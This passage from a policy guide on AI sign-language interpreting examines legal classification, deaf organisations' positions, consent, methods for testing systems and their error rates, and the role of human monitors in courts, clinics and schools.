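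None of the draft's courtroom examples involves translating between languages. A vendor could argue that sign-to-text is just another way of writing down what a witness says. A deaf association could answer that translation, unlike transcription, replaces the witness's own words. That difference is real, but "interpreting facts" in the Act seems to mean the judge's work of deciding what happened. On the draft's reasoning, sign-language interpreting alone therefore probably falls outside the category, though software that also summarised the key arguments or assessed the evidence for the judge could fall inside it.

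The education category covers AI that evaluates what a student has learned. Software that marks signed answers would belong there, while an avatar that signs a lesson probably would not. It is less clear whether the category covers software that translates a pupil's signed answer for a human examiner to mark. If a second AI system marked the translation, the two would count as one high-risk system under the Commission's approach.

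The classification depends on the maker's declared purpose, and a maker can't escape it just by adding a human checker. Oddly, a school might therefore have a legal duty to oversee software that marks a signing test, while a court using software to interpret a trial might have no such duty under this Act. The court would still have to respect the defendant's separate right to an interpreter.

Even the duties that clearly apply will take effect later than planned. The law firm Arthur Cox gives their original start date for these categories as 2 August 2026, and Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, confirms that it is now 2 December 2027. The guidelines may also change. According to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, the Commission presented the draft in May 2026 without an adoption timetable, and even the final version will not bind the courts.

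### Where deaf organisations draw the line

The European Union of the Deaf (EUD) takes a firmer position than the AI Act does. A report it commissioned, *Sign Language in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Venade, 2025), includes a declaration against imposing AI as a substitute for professional interpreters, especially in education, justice, health, political life and employment. The declaration calls human interpretation "vital" in complex, emotional or high-stakes situations. Where AI is used, EUD wants users to know it, humans to be able to review and correct the output, and complaint procedures to be available in national sign languages. Signly, a sign-language technology company, supported the project, so these demands are unlikely to reflect hostility to the industry.

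The case for EUD's position is partly about accuracy and partly about who suffers from mistakes. When a hospital replaces an interpreter with an app, the hospital saves the fee and the deaf patient bears the errors, perhaps without finding out about them. If enough hospitals do this, interpreters will have less work and fewer people will train, so patients who later want a human interpreter may not find one.

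De Meulder (2025), in *Deaf in AI*, uses the phrase "slippery slope rights" for a related process, in which deaf people first reject a measure as inadequate and institutions later make it normal. Her example is interpreting by video link in hospitals. Deaf patients objected to unreliable connections, poor privacy and the difficulty of trusting someone on a screen, but healthcare providers now accept video interpreting in some medical situations. De Meulder, who is deaf, fears that AI could spread in a similar way, from train stations to hospitals and courts.

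She also reports that in 2018 the World Federation of the Deaf and the world association of sign-language interpreters took a position similar to EUD's, treating human interpreters as the primary or preferred form of access in medical care, education, live broadcasting and legal proceedings.

The British Deaf Association is more open, describing itself as "neither for or against" AI signing in principle. It thinks a large increase in translated websites could be a tremendous step forward. But it warns that government departments could buy systems that look cheap but cost more in the long run, and it asks who would be liable for a mistranslation. A court isn't ready to use the software until it can answer that question.

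### Sorting conversations into tiers

Developers usually respond by offering AI for some conversations and humans for others. Signapse proposes three tiers. Human interpreters handle healthcare appointments, legal proceedings and government procurement. AI handles directions, shops, public information points and routine administrative questions. In the middle tier, AI interprets workplace meetings and training sessions with a human interpreter on standby.

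Deciding by setting whether AI may be used has advantages over a single rule. It saves scarce human interpreters for the conversations where people need them most, and gives deaf people some access in places that would never book an interpreter. Signapse sells AI signing and works with a company that supplies human interpreters, so it gains from both. It still rules out its own product for courts and medical appointments.

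The middle tier is the weak part, because a standby interpreter who isn't watching can't catch an error that reads as a sensible sentence. Location is also a poor guide to risk. Signapse includes the hospital reception desk among the everyday gaps that AI could fill, but a patient there may tell the receptionist that her chest hurts.

The SAFE-AI Task Force, an American-led group of interpreting companies, interpreters, researchers and technology developers, has tried to make these decisions more systematic. Its guidance (SAFE-AI Task Force, 2024) is based on safety and wellbeing, transparency, human oversight, privacy, and the autonomy of people who use interpreting. In August 2025, the task force released a toolkit with the Coalition for Sign Language Equity in Technology (CoSET), which advocates for deaf people's interests in AI.

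MultiLingual's *SAFE AI Task Force and CoSET Release “AI Interpreting Solutions Evaluation Toolkit”* describes five checklists. One scores each use by risk and sets out when to hand over to a human interpreter. Three others cover the organisation's readiness, particular settings such as healthcare and law, and the choice of vendor. The last gives buyers wording for contracts, including mandatory pilots and human backup. This wording may be the most useful part, because buyers have more bargaining power before signing than after.

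In a presentation to a Colorado advisory board, CoSET (2024) called AI interpreting a potential solution for people who otherwise can't follow the work of the legislature. Its test is whether a use is "Deaf-Safe", which MultiLingual's *CoSET SAFE AI Task Force Proposes a Risk Framework for Automated Interpreting* describes as expanding access without causing harmful or dangerous miscommunication. The second condition is hard to apply without evidence of how often a system causes such miscommunication.

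### When no interpreter can come

The most persuasive argument for using AI sooner is that some people now get no interpreter. For example, a deaf woman might arrive at a hospital on a Saturday night when the nearest interpreter can't come until Monday. Staff write notes in English, which she reads with difficulty, then ask her teenage son to interpret. He may hide bad news from her or not know the medical words, so even imperfect software might do better. A rule that forbids AI until it matches a qualified interpreter would leave her relying on her son.

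This is a serious point, and waiting can also do harm, but the size of the problem varies. Signapse claims that for every high-stakes appointment with an interpreter, there are dozens of everyday exchanges without one, but gives no source for the number. De Meulder cites a wave of retirements in Sweden and a shortage in Germany, but also a saturated market in Finland, where interpreters worry about job security. If one country can have enough interpreters, a government elsewhere can't treat its own shortage as unavoidable.

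The people who would use the software in an emergency are also less keen on it than the argument suggests. The Interpreting SAFE-AI Task Force (2024) presented surveys of 243 users of interpreting services, of whom 40% thought automated interpreting mostly or totally suitable for non-urgent conversations, but only 26% thought so for urgent ones. The difference may be because mistakes in urgent conversations are often dangerous.

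An interpreter in New York who took part in the surveys suggested a reasonable compromise. In an emergency, automated interpreting would start at once, and a human interpreter would take over when staff found one. In the hospital, the software could help the woman say where it hurts, and she could confirm the answer by pointing. The interpreter would go through anything important again on arrival. A doctor might have to act on the first answers, but if an operation can safely wait until Monday, consent should wait too. A court can postpone a guilty plea, so the same reasoning does little to justify using AI to interpret one.

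### Whether human interpreting is the right standard

De Meulder thinks the purpose of AI interpretation is to support the ways deaf people already combine signing, writing, captions and other tools. In her view, most of this debate misunderstands that purpose, because researchers and associations rank human interpreters above AI and then ask whether AI has caught up.

De Meulder describes an ordinary day for a well-educated deaf person like herself. At work, the human interpreter doesn't know the subject and struggles to keep up. At the doctor's office, the person chooses a speech-to-text app over an interpreter because it feels more private, although the app makes mistakes. At a meeting with a teacher, the school sends an interpreter the person has never met, and the conversation is strained. Deaf people also often have to brief interpreters, watch them constantly and manage the relationship.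 She quotes the deaf authors Hall, Brick and Millios, who wrote that "if Deaf people could go without interpreters, they would".

This is a good objection to any rule that makes deaf people use an interpreter for their own protection. An adult who prefers to discuss an embarrassing illness through an app has a reason that accuracy scores don't measure. The objection also gives courts a reason to compare the software with the interpreter they would actually get. An interpreter without the right skills may be a poor safeguard, though the obvious remedy is to find a qualified one.

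De Meulder does not argue for AI in court. Her imagined day ends with a hearing about workplace discrimination, where the court provides AI to save money although the person has asked for a qualified interpreter. She also notes that the people who gain most from AI tools tend to read and write the majority language well. Someone with a history of language deprivation may not be able to rely on reading and writing.

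In court, a deaf person's preference does not settle whether AI may be used, because the judge and the other side also depend on the interpretation. A deaf witness may be happy with an app, but the man she identifies also has an interest in whether it spelled his name correctly.

De Meulder reports interviews with deaf people in Europe that suggest a more practical way to divide the work. The interviewees tended to prefer AI for short, spontaneous, one-way exchanges with little at stake, and an interpreter for long, planned or two-way conversations with serious consequences. Most of this fits the five questions, but a spontaneous exchange can also have serious consequences, as when someone is arrested.

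### How little experience users have had

CSA Research, a language-industry research firm, carried out two surveys for the SAFE-AI Task Force, with 2,543 respondents in total. Only about 22 (1%) of the 2,236 people who answered a question about automated sign language had used or tested it moderately or extensively. Of the 77 users who rated the results, 29% called them good or excellent. Automated captions had far more users, and 53% of the 944 people who rated them called them good or excellent.

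Two-thirds of all respondents were interpreters, who know the work well but could lose income to machines. The figures for users of interpreting services are more relevant here, though they mix spoken and signed languages. Among the 243 users who judged suitability, 54% accepted automated interpreting for low-risk conversations and 16% for high-risk ones. Among 263 users, 78% fully trusted a face-to-face interpreter, 56% a remote interpreter, 21% an untrained bilingual person and 10% an app provided by the organisation.

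The SAFE-AI surveys began in late 2023, before the systems announced in 2026, so the results mostly reflect people's expectations. A better system or a bad experience with one might change people's minds.

Atwell, Bragg and colleagues (2025), in *Nothing about us without us*, asked a smaller but more international group about sign-language technology. Of the 42 respondents, 21 were deaf, 12 were hard of hearing and nine were hearing. Most supported developing the technology, but only one had no concerns. The two most common worries, each with 28 votes, were that hearing people would make the money and that few deaf people would lead or contribute to the work. Poor performance worried 52% of the deaf respondents and 25% of those who were hard of hearing.

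Some respondents feared that the technology would replace interpreters, while others wanted it for times when no interpreter was available. The questionnaire was available in ten written languages but no signed ones, so it probably missed many of those who depend most on signing. Because so few people responded, the percentages are best read as examples of what people worry about.

### Whether consent is free when the alternative is delay

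Suppose a family court tells a deaf mother that it can hear her case today with an AI app or in five weeks with an interpreter. She hasn't seen her son for two months, so she chooses the app and signs a consent form. Because she wants to see her son, her signature is almost no evidence of whether she trusts the app.

When a deaf person agrees to use an AI interpreting app, a useful test is to ask what she would choose if a human interpreter were also available today. If she would choose the interpreter, she is accepting the app only because of the delay. The SAFE-AI surveys found signs that such pressures affect people's choices. Of 250 users of interpreting services, 39% said they might choose a machine if they had to pay for the interpreter themselves, and 76% said they might choose a person if someone else paid. Delay can also put pressure on a defendant in custody, who could face five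 more weeks in a cell while waiting for an interpreter.

The court can make it easier to refuse AI interpretation. According to EUD's declaration, freedom of choice requires several good options. The court can give the mother a firm date with an interpreter and arrange contact with her son in the meantime. In other cases, it might extend a deadline or release someone who would otherwise wait in custody. It is fair for the court to bear the burden of these steps because it is responsible for providing access.

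The mother also needs to understand what she is agreeing to. If the court uses the app to explain the app's weaknesses, the app may mistranslate the explanation too. A human interpreter could explain them by video link in ten minutes, or the court could show a recording by a deaf signer and let her ask questions afterwards. If a video interpreter is available for longer than ten minutes, the court should ask why that interpreter can't do the hearing. She should be able to stop using the app partway through the hearing without the judge treating her as difficult.

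Her decision can affect other deaf people. If most parents accept the app to avoid the wait, the court may book fewer interpreters, and the next parent may wait ten weeks instead of five. De Meulder reports anecdotal evidence that services in some European countries already direct young deaf adults to speech-to-text when their interpreting hours run out. An advisory group of the SAFE-AI Task Force found that when users of ASL interpreting discussed what they wanted from automated interpreting, 60.5% of the talk was about controls set by the language community, compared with 24.9% about the authority and independence of individual users.

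Even if the mother consented freely, her consent wouldn't make the app more accurate or protect the boy and his father from a wrong translation. A decision about where a child lives should therefore wait for an interpreter, with temporary arrangements to limit the harm. If the court can't offer an interpreter within a reasonable time, it should record that none was available. Recording only that the mother consented to AI would hide the shortage from the people who decide how many interpreters to pay for.

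## Testing a system before use

A court, clinic or school needs to know how well an AI interpreter performs with the deaf people who will use it there. Vendors' published scores rarely show this, because they come from tests with other signers discussing other subjects. The institution can find out by running its own test.

The test below would suit a county court that wants software to translate the signed videos people send in reply to hearing notices. A clinic or school could adapt it to its own conversations.

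### Recruiting signers and recording them

The court can start with its interpreter bookings, which show who comes. Perhaps many are over 60, some grew up abroad and a few needed a deaf interpreter. It can then pay volunteers who resemble them to test the software, including left-handed people, users of regional signs and people who learned to sign late. If the court leaves out people with dysfluent signing, it has no evidence that the software works for them. Staff would then have to recognise such signers and send them to an interpreter, which is hard for staff who don't sign.

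The court can give each volunteer a situation, such as an operation on the day of the hearing, and ask them to explain it in their own way. Volunteers shouldn't work from an English script, because their signing will tend to follow the English. The situations should include denials, dates, fingerspelled names, and people whom the signer places in the signing space and mentions again a minute later. A few videos should show somebody sitting still or scratching an arm, to test whether the software produces a sentence when nobody is signing. Volunteers should film on their own phones at home, since the real videos will be made that way.

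A system that will interpret live conversations should be tested in live conversations. In a test at a clinic's reception desk, for example, a hearing member of staff should read the AI's output and reply to it, because an error in the output changes what both people say next.

To test an avatar, the court can show the avatar's signing to deaf volunteers and ask them to retell the message. Asking whether they understood is less useful, because someone who saw "You must answer" when the judge said the opposite will still say yes.

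Volunteers acting out a situation are calmer than a defendant who fears prison, so the results will probably flatter the software.

### Grading errors by severity

Before anyone reads the AI's output, a deaf expert and a hearing interpreter should watch each recording and agree on what the signer meant. If they can't tell, they ask the signer. They need to do this first because a fluent English sentence can persuade people that the signing means the same thing. The two experts then grade the output separately, according to the harm an error could do in the service where the system will be used.

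| Grade | What it means | Signer's meaning | AI's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| No error | Same meaning in any wording | "I am unable to attend" | "I can't come" |
| Minor | Loses a detail that nobody will act on | "My older sister will drive me" | "My sister will drive me" |
| Moderate | Causes delay, but somebody will notice in time | "Please send the form again" | "Please send the letter again" |
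| Serious | Changes the meaning in a way that could alter a decision | "I will be in hospital that day" | "I will be there that day" |

The grade given to an error depends on the service. Omitting "older" from "older sister" does no harm in a message about transport, but in an assault case it could lead the police to the wrong sister.

The court should report the number of serious errors separately, because one sentence wrongly interpreted as a confession would barely lower the average grade if the other 299 were interpreted well. The court should also report how often the experts disagreed, since frequent disagreement makes the error count less reliable.

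### Comparing the software with interpreters

Qualified interpreters should then interpret the same recordings once, without rewinding. The experts grade transcripts of the interpreters' work mixed with the AI's output, without knowing which is which. In a real conversation an interpreter would stop to clear up an ambiguity, so the interpreters should mark where they would have asked a question. The experts can count those places separately from errors.

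Comparing the software's readings with those of human interpreters shows which recordings were hard for both. If three interpreters and the software all misread one man's fingerspelling, the problem may be the video, but if only the software misreads it, he needs a human interpreter.

The results also need breaking down by group. In a hypothetical test of 600 utterances (sentences or short replies), the software makes 12 serious errors, a rate of 2%. Five occur in 480 utterances from younger signers, or about 1%, and seven in 120 from older signers, or nearly 6%. The overall rate is therefore a poor guide to an older signer's risk. Each group has to be large enough to support a conclusion, so the court should decide which groups matter before it recruits signers for the test.

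### Why common scores mislead

All this takes many hours, and a vendor may suggest an automatic score instead. The most common is BLEU, which measures word overlap with a human translation. Suppose a human translates a man's signing as "I did not take the money from the office." One system misses his headshake and leaves out the "not", while another paraphrases him correctly. BLEU could score the first system higher because its output shares more words with the human translation.

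| Output | Single words shared | Two-word sequences | Three-word sequences | Four-word sequences | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I took the money from the office" | 6 of 7 | 4 of 6 | 3 of 5 | 2 of 4 | About 48 |
| "I never took that cash from the office" | 4 of 8 | 2 of 7 | 1 of 6 | 0 of 5 | 0 |

BLEU multiplies the four fractions, takes the fourth root and applies a penalty if the output is shorter than the human translation. If any fraction is zero, the whole score is zero. Some versions soften this rule, which would raise the accurate sentence's score to about 19, but the false confession would still score more than twice as high.

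In *A Critical Study of Automatic Evaluation in Sign Language Translation*, Yazdani, Hamidullah and colleagues (2025) measured how paraphrasing real output affects its BLEU score. They ran four translation systems on 642 sentences from German weather forecasts and had a language model reword the results. The best system's score fell from 28.2 to 12.7, and the other three also lost more than half. When the researchers accepted ten paraphrases alongside the original human translation, the best system's score on the reworded text rose to 34.2. A low BLEU score may therefore reflect only a different choice of words.

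The study compared six measures. BLEURT, which estimates closeness of meaning, rose slightly after the rewording. So did most of the scores from language models acting as judges, although this may be partly because language models give higher scores to text that another language model wrote. Scores also varied widely between judges. On a scale of 0 to 100, the weakest system averaged 38 from one judge and 75 from another for the same sentences. A vendor can make a poor system look good by reporting only the second judge's score.

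The researchers also used a language model to sort the output by how much of it was hallucinated. In the weakest system, 177 of the 642 sentences were complete hallucinations. In the best system, 24 were, and only 296 had no hallucination. Every measure gave lower scores to sentences with worse hallucinations, so automatic scores can help rule out very bad systems. But Yazdani and colleagues suspect that BLEURT and the language-model judges score a sentence too highly when it contains a subtle hallucination that reads well, the kind a court most needs to find. The sorting model compared text with text, and no deaf person checked its labels against the signing.

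### What happens when the hands disappear

*Beyond BLEU* (Ranum, Fish and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a good score shows that a system is reading the signing at all. The researchers covered parts of the signer in the video and reran six systems. With both hands hidden, three kept 80% to 83% of their BLEU scores on the German forecasts.

A system may legitimately score some points with the signer's hands covered, since the face and mouth also carry meaning. But with the hands and face both covered, the five systems trained without glosses still averaged 7.3 BLEU points. Under normal conditions, only 2.5 points separated the best of the six systems from the worst. A buyer comparing two systems on BLEU may therefore see a difference smaller than the score a system can get with the signer's hands and face hidden.

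Ranum and colleagues trace much of the problem to grammatical words such as "in" and "the", which account for 37% of the BLEU score. Signers often use no separate sign for these words, and a language model can supply them from patterns in its training text. Weather forecasts are also repetitive. The correct translations of 31 test sentences appeared word for word in the training data, and those sentences averaged 52.5 BLEU, compared with 21.4 for the rest.

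A court can test the software by covering the signer's hands in a few videos. If the software still produces a detailed, confident sentence, the sentence is probably a guess. The court should also keep its test recordings out of the vendor's training data, by contract if the videos have to pass through the vendor's server.

### Scoring by questions about the meaning

Asking questions about a translation is a better way to score it automatically. SLU-2K, a multiple-choice test by Testa and colleagues, revealed differences that barely showed in BLEU scores. The two specialised systems tested had BLEU scores of 25.7 and 24.3 on the German forecasts, but the first answered 77.6% of the questions about numbers correctly and the second 66.8%. On everyday Chinese Sign Language, the first system answered only 25.3% of the number questions correctly. At that rate, a court that relied on it for dates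 or sums of money would get most of them wrong.

The scores should be interpreted with caution because the researchers had removed questions that a language model could guess. Two general-purpose models whose translations were almost worthless scored 5% to 7%, far below the 20% expected from choosing at random among five answers. The same language model wrote the questions and chose the answers, so its weaknesses could affect both.

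As safeguards, the question test in *Beyond BLEU* includes questions about negation and lets the answering model choose "not stated" when a translation lacks the information. The test also distinguished two systems with nearly equal BLEU scores. On the forecasts, CiCo scored 23.6 and SingleStream 23.5, but the model answered 56.2% of the questions correctly from CiCo's translations and 65.5% from those of SingleStream, which had learned from glosses.

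Ranum and colleagues checked whether the question test detects a reversed meaning by using pairs of written sentences with nearly the same words. Some pairs meant the same thing, while others differed in meaning because of a small change, such as swapping two people's roles. Given one pair of each kind, the question test scored the true paraphrase higher 83% of the time and BLEU did so 61% of the time; chance would be 50%. But in English, sentences with the altered meaning still earned 55.7% of the marks, because most of their facts were unchanged. Similarly, "I took the money from the office" would keep its marks for the money and the office, although the man had denied taking anything.

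The question test also matched human judgement better than BLEU did, but that evidence comes from translation between spoken languages. Nobody has yet shown that its scores reflect which errors deaf experts consider serious in a court or clinic. The test takes two or three minutes of computing for each extra system, so a buyer could use it to narrow a list of vendors before the human graders start work.

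### How many utterances are enough

Software that makes no serious errors in a test may still make them in use. Suppose it interprets 300 utterances without a serious error. If its true rate of serious errors were 1%, the chance of this result would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5%, and at any higher rate the chance would be smaller. The court can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than about 1%.

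For any clean test of reasonable size, this upper bound is about three divided by the number of utterances, a formula known as the rule of three. A bound of 1% still allows six serious errors in a police interview of 600 utterances. To claim a rate below 0.1%, the court needs about 3,000 clean utterances. Even at a rate of 0.1%, an interview of 600 utterances would have a 45% chance of containing at least one serious error. If the test of 300 finds one serious error, the bound rises from 1% to about 1.6%.

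This arithmetic assumes that the utterances are independent, but those from the same signer aren't. If the software misreads a woman's regional sign for "six" once, it will probably misread it every time. If it correctly interprets her clear, standard signing, her thirtieth utterance adds little to what the first ten showed. A common correction divides the number of utterances by 1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*, where *m* is the number from each signer and *r* measures how alike one signer's results are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical.

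Suppose a system interprets 300 utterances without a serious error, and *r* is 0.1. If ten signers contributed 30 utterances each, the divisor is 3.9, so the test is worth only about 77 independent utterances. The upper bound rises to 3.9%, or up to 23 serious errors in the police interview. Spreading the same 300 utterances across 100 signers, with three from each, lowers the divisor to 1.2 and the bound to 1.2%.

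*r* is hard to estimate from a clean test, because the test contains no serious errors. The court can look at how minor errors cluster, or try several values. If the software either works for a person or fails them completely, only the number of signers matters. A test with ten signers could then come out clean even if the software fails about one user in four.

Published tests rarely show how a system would perform with a new signer. Ranum and colleagues resampled their test sentences and found that scores on the German forecasts could vary by about 2.5 percentage points either way, at least seven times the variation from generating a new set of questions. But all the forecasts come from nine interpreters, so resampling the sentences can't show how the systems would perform with a tenth person, let alone a frightened defendant.

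A strong claim therefore requires a large test. If each signer supplies ten utterances and *r* is 0.1, showing an error rate below 0.1% takes 5,700 clean utterances from 570 signers. At three minutes per utterance, each grader would need 285 hours. Few courts could do that alone, but a national court service could run one large test and let local courts check the groups and regional signs that it missed.

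### What the evaluation toolkit asks of buyers

The toolkit from the SAFE-AI Task Force and CoSET helps buyers organise some of this work. According to Slator's *AI Interpreting Solutions Evaluation Toolkit*, buyers weigh the product's technical fitness and the total cost of adopting it. They mark some items as "ready" or "not ready" and add up the results. They also rate each intended use on a five-point scale from no risk to high risk, and run an internal pilot in real conditions.

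The AI Interpreting Solutions Evaluation Toolkit has ten categories for judging a vendor, including accessibility, privacy, stability and arrangements for handing over to a human, according to MultiLingual. These categories are useful because a smooth demonstration can hide problems. In Localization Today's *Inside the AI Interpreting Solutions Evaluation Toolkit* (2026), a podcast with people behind the project, Jeff Shaul of CoSET said that testing with the people who will depend on a product tends to be an afterthought. His colleague Molly Glass, a deaf interpreter, wanted platforms to collect their error rates and share them with all users.

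Shaul also argued against rating risk on a single scale from low to high. He would look separately at what the technology can do, what the individual needs and where the conversation takes place. A mistake in interpreting a restaurant order, for example, is usually harmless but can be dangerous if the customer has a peanut allergy. A test that includes only typical customers would miss that danger, so a court or clinic should also write test situations involving people with unusual needs.

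According to Slator, the toolkit deliberately leaves low and high risk undefined so that organisations can judge risk in their own context. That is reasonable for a guide covering many kinds of institution, but it lets a hospital short of money classify a risky use as moderate risk. Shaul himself described the checklists as a starting point.

The published toolkit is only Part A. Part B is meant to cover technical specifications, including performance measures and minimum expectations for a model, and Part C the law. Buyers can therefore learn from Part A that a pilot is necessary, but not what error rate is acceptable. In December 2025, Gallaudet University's *Professor contributes to first comprehensive framework* said only that all three parts would appear eventually. MultiLingual's *Inside the AI Interpreting Solutions Evaluation Toolkit*, a summary of the podcast, described Parts B and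 C as expected "later this year", apparently meaning 2026. Neither seems to have come out by October 2026.

### When to reject a system

The court should write down its limits before it sees any results, or it will be tempted to accept whatever the software achieves. It should reject the software for the intended use if any of the following is true:

- The upper bound on serious errors, after allowing for repeated signers, is above the limit.
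- The software makes more serious errors than the qualified interpreters did on the same recordings, and an interpreter could do the job in time.
- It does much worse with one group, and staff have no dependable way to send that group to an interpreter.
- It produces statements when nobody is signing.
- The vendor refuses an independent test, or won't say when it changes the model.

The limit on errors depends on what happens after an error. If a qualified translator checks every signed reply before the court acts on it, the court can tolerate more errors than if a clerk acts on the English alone. But a system that fails the test shouldn't pass merely because somebody promises to watch it more closely.

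If a system fails, the vendor may fix the errors and ask for another test. The second test needs new recordings, since the vendor may have corrected only the sentences in the first test. The court should also report the first failure, because a poor system that takes enough tests will eventually pass one by luck.

### When to test again

A pass applies only to the version the court tested. If the vendor replaces the language model, the English may become smoother while errors with negation increase, and nobody at the counter would notice. The contract should require notice before any update and let the court keep the old version until it has tested the new one. If the vendor can't offer that, the court should suspend the service when the model changes.

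The quickest check is to run the old recordings through the new version and compare the output, provided the volunteers agreed to this use of their videos. If new serious errors appear, the court has reason to stop immediately. Even if none appear, it also needs to test the update on recordings the vendor has never seen before approving it. If it tests only 300 new utterances, it can claim at best a 1% upper bound on the new version's error rate, even if the old version passed a test of 3,000.

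The court should also test the software again if it changes the cameras, starts serving a different group of signers or wants to use the software for another kind of conversation. A test on replies to hearing notices does not show how well the software interprets witness statements.

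## Choosing the monitor, the timing and the powers

Software that passes its test will still make some serious errors, so the court, clinic or school needs someone who can catch them. That could be an interpreter, the deaf person or the official running the conversation, but some of them can see errors that others can't.

### What each possible monitor can see

Suppose a deaf tenant tells a housing judge that she paid her rent in March but not in April. The software misses her headshake and prints "I paid in March and April." The sentence makes sense and the judge doesn't know sign language, so he writes it down.

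A therapist or examiner who doesn't sign is in the same position. They can watch for a few crude warning signs, such as text that appears while the signer's hands are in her lap or a minute of signing that produces only four words, but the error about April would show neither.

The tenant could catch the missing "not" herself, but only if the screen faces her, she reads English well enough to notice the error, and she looks before the judge moves on. She may be watching the judge's face instead. If the software speaks its output aloud, she has no text to check.

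Deaf people find ways to cope with interpreting errors. Locker, who studied interpreters in university classrooms, asked deaf people there how they did so. But university students have probably had more practice with written English than many tenants, and a student who misses part of a lecture can borrow someone's notes. If the tenant corrects an error, she may also seem to be changing her story. She should always be able to see the output and stop it, but the court shouldn't rely on her as its only check.

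A qualified hearing interpreter can check the interpretation in both directions, because she hears the judge and sees the signing. She is weakest at understanding unusual signing. Bentley-Sassaman and Dawson (2012), in *Deaf-Hearing Interpreter Teams*, note that hearing interpreters typically learn ASL later in life and don't always have the proficiency they need.

A deaf interpreter is more likely to understand such signing, and can compare it directly with text on a screen. Checking an avatar is harder for him because he can't hear what the judge said. Captions help only if they are right. If the speech recogniser transcribes "fifteen" as "fifty", the captions and the avatar will both show the wrong number, so he won't see a mismatch.

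| Monitor | Checking sign-to-text | Checking text-to-sign |
|---|---|---|
| Hearing interpreter | Yes, but may misread unusual signing | Yes |
| Deaf interpreter | Yes, if the output is on a screen | Only with reliable captions or a hearing partner |
| Deaf participant | Only if she reads well and can see the output | Can tell that the signing looks odd, but not whether it matches the speech |
| Official who doesn't sign | Can notice nonsense | No |

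### How interpreters check each other

Live monitoring is already part of an interpreter's job. On long assignments, sign-language interpreters work in pairs. One interprets while the other follows both languages and looks for errors. NAJIT (2026), the American association of court interpreters and translators, suggests swapping roles every 15 to 20 minutes. It wants a team for any legal proceeding that may involve more than 30 minutes of continuous simultaneous interpreting, or 60 minutes of consecutive interpreting.

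The monitoring interpreter can often correct her partner without stopping the hearing. The fact sheet *American Sign Language Interpreter Teams* (National Consortium of Interpreter Education Centers, 2010) describes her discreetly signing or speaking a correction, or writing a note to discuss at the break. The two occasionally ask permission to confer, mostly when a deaf witness is testifying.

Fatigue is one of the main reasons for working in pairs. *Prolonged turns in interpreting* (Moser-Mercer, Künzli and Korac, 1998) found that interpreters who work for more than about 30 minutes at a stretch risk a decline in quality. NAJIT's *When Perception is not a Reality*, drawing on second-hand accounts of research, warns that a tired interpreter may carry on for another half an hour before noticing the decline.

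Monitoring is less demanding than interpreting, according to NAJIT, but attention still fades. *Team performance on monitoring tasks* (Ilgen, Hollenbeck and colleagues, 1995) reports on 80 people who worked in teams of four through two three-hour sessions of a naval command simulation. Their performance declined over time and after a critical signal. If the same happens in interpreting, a monitor who has just caught one serious error may be more likely to miss the next.

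Bentley-Sassaman and Dawson explain that both interpreters in a deaf-hearing team work throughout and check each other constantly. The hearing interpreter attends to the hearing person, and the deaf interpreter attends mainly to the deaf person. They interviewed six deaf and six hearing interpreters, and described research on this teamwork as sparse. Pairs of any kind can work badly, and NAJIT's *Team Interpreting Standards* reports that difficult experiences with teammates lead many interpreters to try working alone, despite the fatigue.

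Even so, a human partner has an advantage over software, because she can fix a sentence before finishing it if she sees her colleague sign "not". The software puts the wrong sentence on the judge's screen, and the monitor has to correct it in front of everybody.

### Whether a live monitor saves interpreter time

The main objection to live monitoring is that the monitor has to follow both languages throughout, so she could usually interpret instead. According to the Knowledge Centre on Translation and Interpretation's *Signed language interpreting in public service and legal settings*, one interpreter can usually cover a meeting of up to an hour. A clinic that pays an interpreter to monitor software in such a meeting uses as much of her time as if she interpreted it herself, and the software adds errors.

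Monitoring is more likely to save time in longer hearings, where one monitor might replace a team of two interpreters. In a three-hour hearing, that would cut six hours of interpreter time to three. But the second interpreter in a team monitors for only 15 or 20 minutes before swapping roles, while a lone monitor would watch for three hours. If the software failed, she would have to interpret alone when she was already tired.

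A monitor working alone could take breaks. When a court can find only one interpreter, NAJIT recommends a ten-minute break after every 30 minutes of interpreting. A three-hour hearing would then need five breaks and last three hours and 50 minutes, so the court would pay for a little under four interpreter hours instead of the six it would pay for with two interpreters. But a lone interpreter taking the same breaks would cost the same and need no software. The software helps only if a monitor can safely work for much longer than an interpreter can, and nobody seems to have tested that.

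Lawyers sometimes hire a second interpreter only to check the first. Janis Palma, a Spanish court interpreter, describes working with one in NAJIT's *When Your “Check Interpreter” Becomes Your “Team Interpreter”* (2019). Palma was interpreting pre-trial testimony about an electrical accident, and the check interpreter supplied words that suited the witness better. This improved the interpreting, but the lawyers paid for two interpreters. After three hours, Palma wished they could have taken turns.

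A more promising reply is that monitors don't have to be interpreters. Understanding a second language is usually easier than speaking or signing it fluently under pressure. A deaf person who reads English very well could monitor sign-to-text, and so could a hearing person who understands BSL better than she signs it. This would enlarge the pool of monitors. They would still need training in the setting's vocabulary, and the institution would need a qualified interpreter on call, because these monitors couldn't take over from the AI.

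A remote monitor doesn't have to travel, which matters if the nearest interpreter lives three hours away. NAJIT accepts a remote partner if the two interpreters can communicate properly during the hearing. However, in a controlled experiment reported in *Remote interpreting* (Moser-Mercer, 2003), interpreters tired significantly faster when they worked remotely. A remote monitor also needs a camera view of the whole signing space, a view of any avatar and a way to interrupt the hearing. She can't monitor two hearings at once, so working remotely saves no time once the hearing starts.

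Delayed review can save more time. In an hour-long benefits interview, the claimant may sign for only 15 minutes. A reviewer can go straight to those minutes, replay the difficult parts and work on a day when nobody needs an interpreter. If an avatar signed the questions, she has to check those too, which removes much of the saving. Checking only a sample of the recordings takes less time but can't protect the people whose recordings she skips.

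Prepared material offers the clearest saving in checking time. If a translator spends an hour checking a signed video about paying fines and 600 people watch it, the checking takes six seconds per viewer. The institution still needs to decide which material requires the most careful checking. CHCF's *AI and Language Access in Health Care* (2026) includes a case study on work by Children's Hospital Los Angeles to distinguish "critical" from "non-critical" translation. A general video about visiting hours could go years without another check, but somebody needs to check every video that contains a patient's dose.

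The objection therefore defeats most plans to save labour through live monitoring, but not plans for recorded or prepared material. A court might still want a live monitor while testing the software to learn how it performs, but it should budget for the monitor as an extra cost.

### The power to stop the conversation

A monitor who can only take notes will watch errors do harm. She needs four powers, which the institution should put in writing and explain to everyone before the conversation starts:

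- to pause the conversation and the software
- to withdraw a wrong sentence and replace it
- to end the use of AI and call for a human interpreter
- to enter a correction, or her doubts, in the record.

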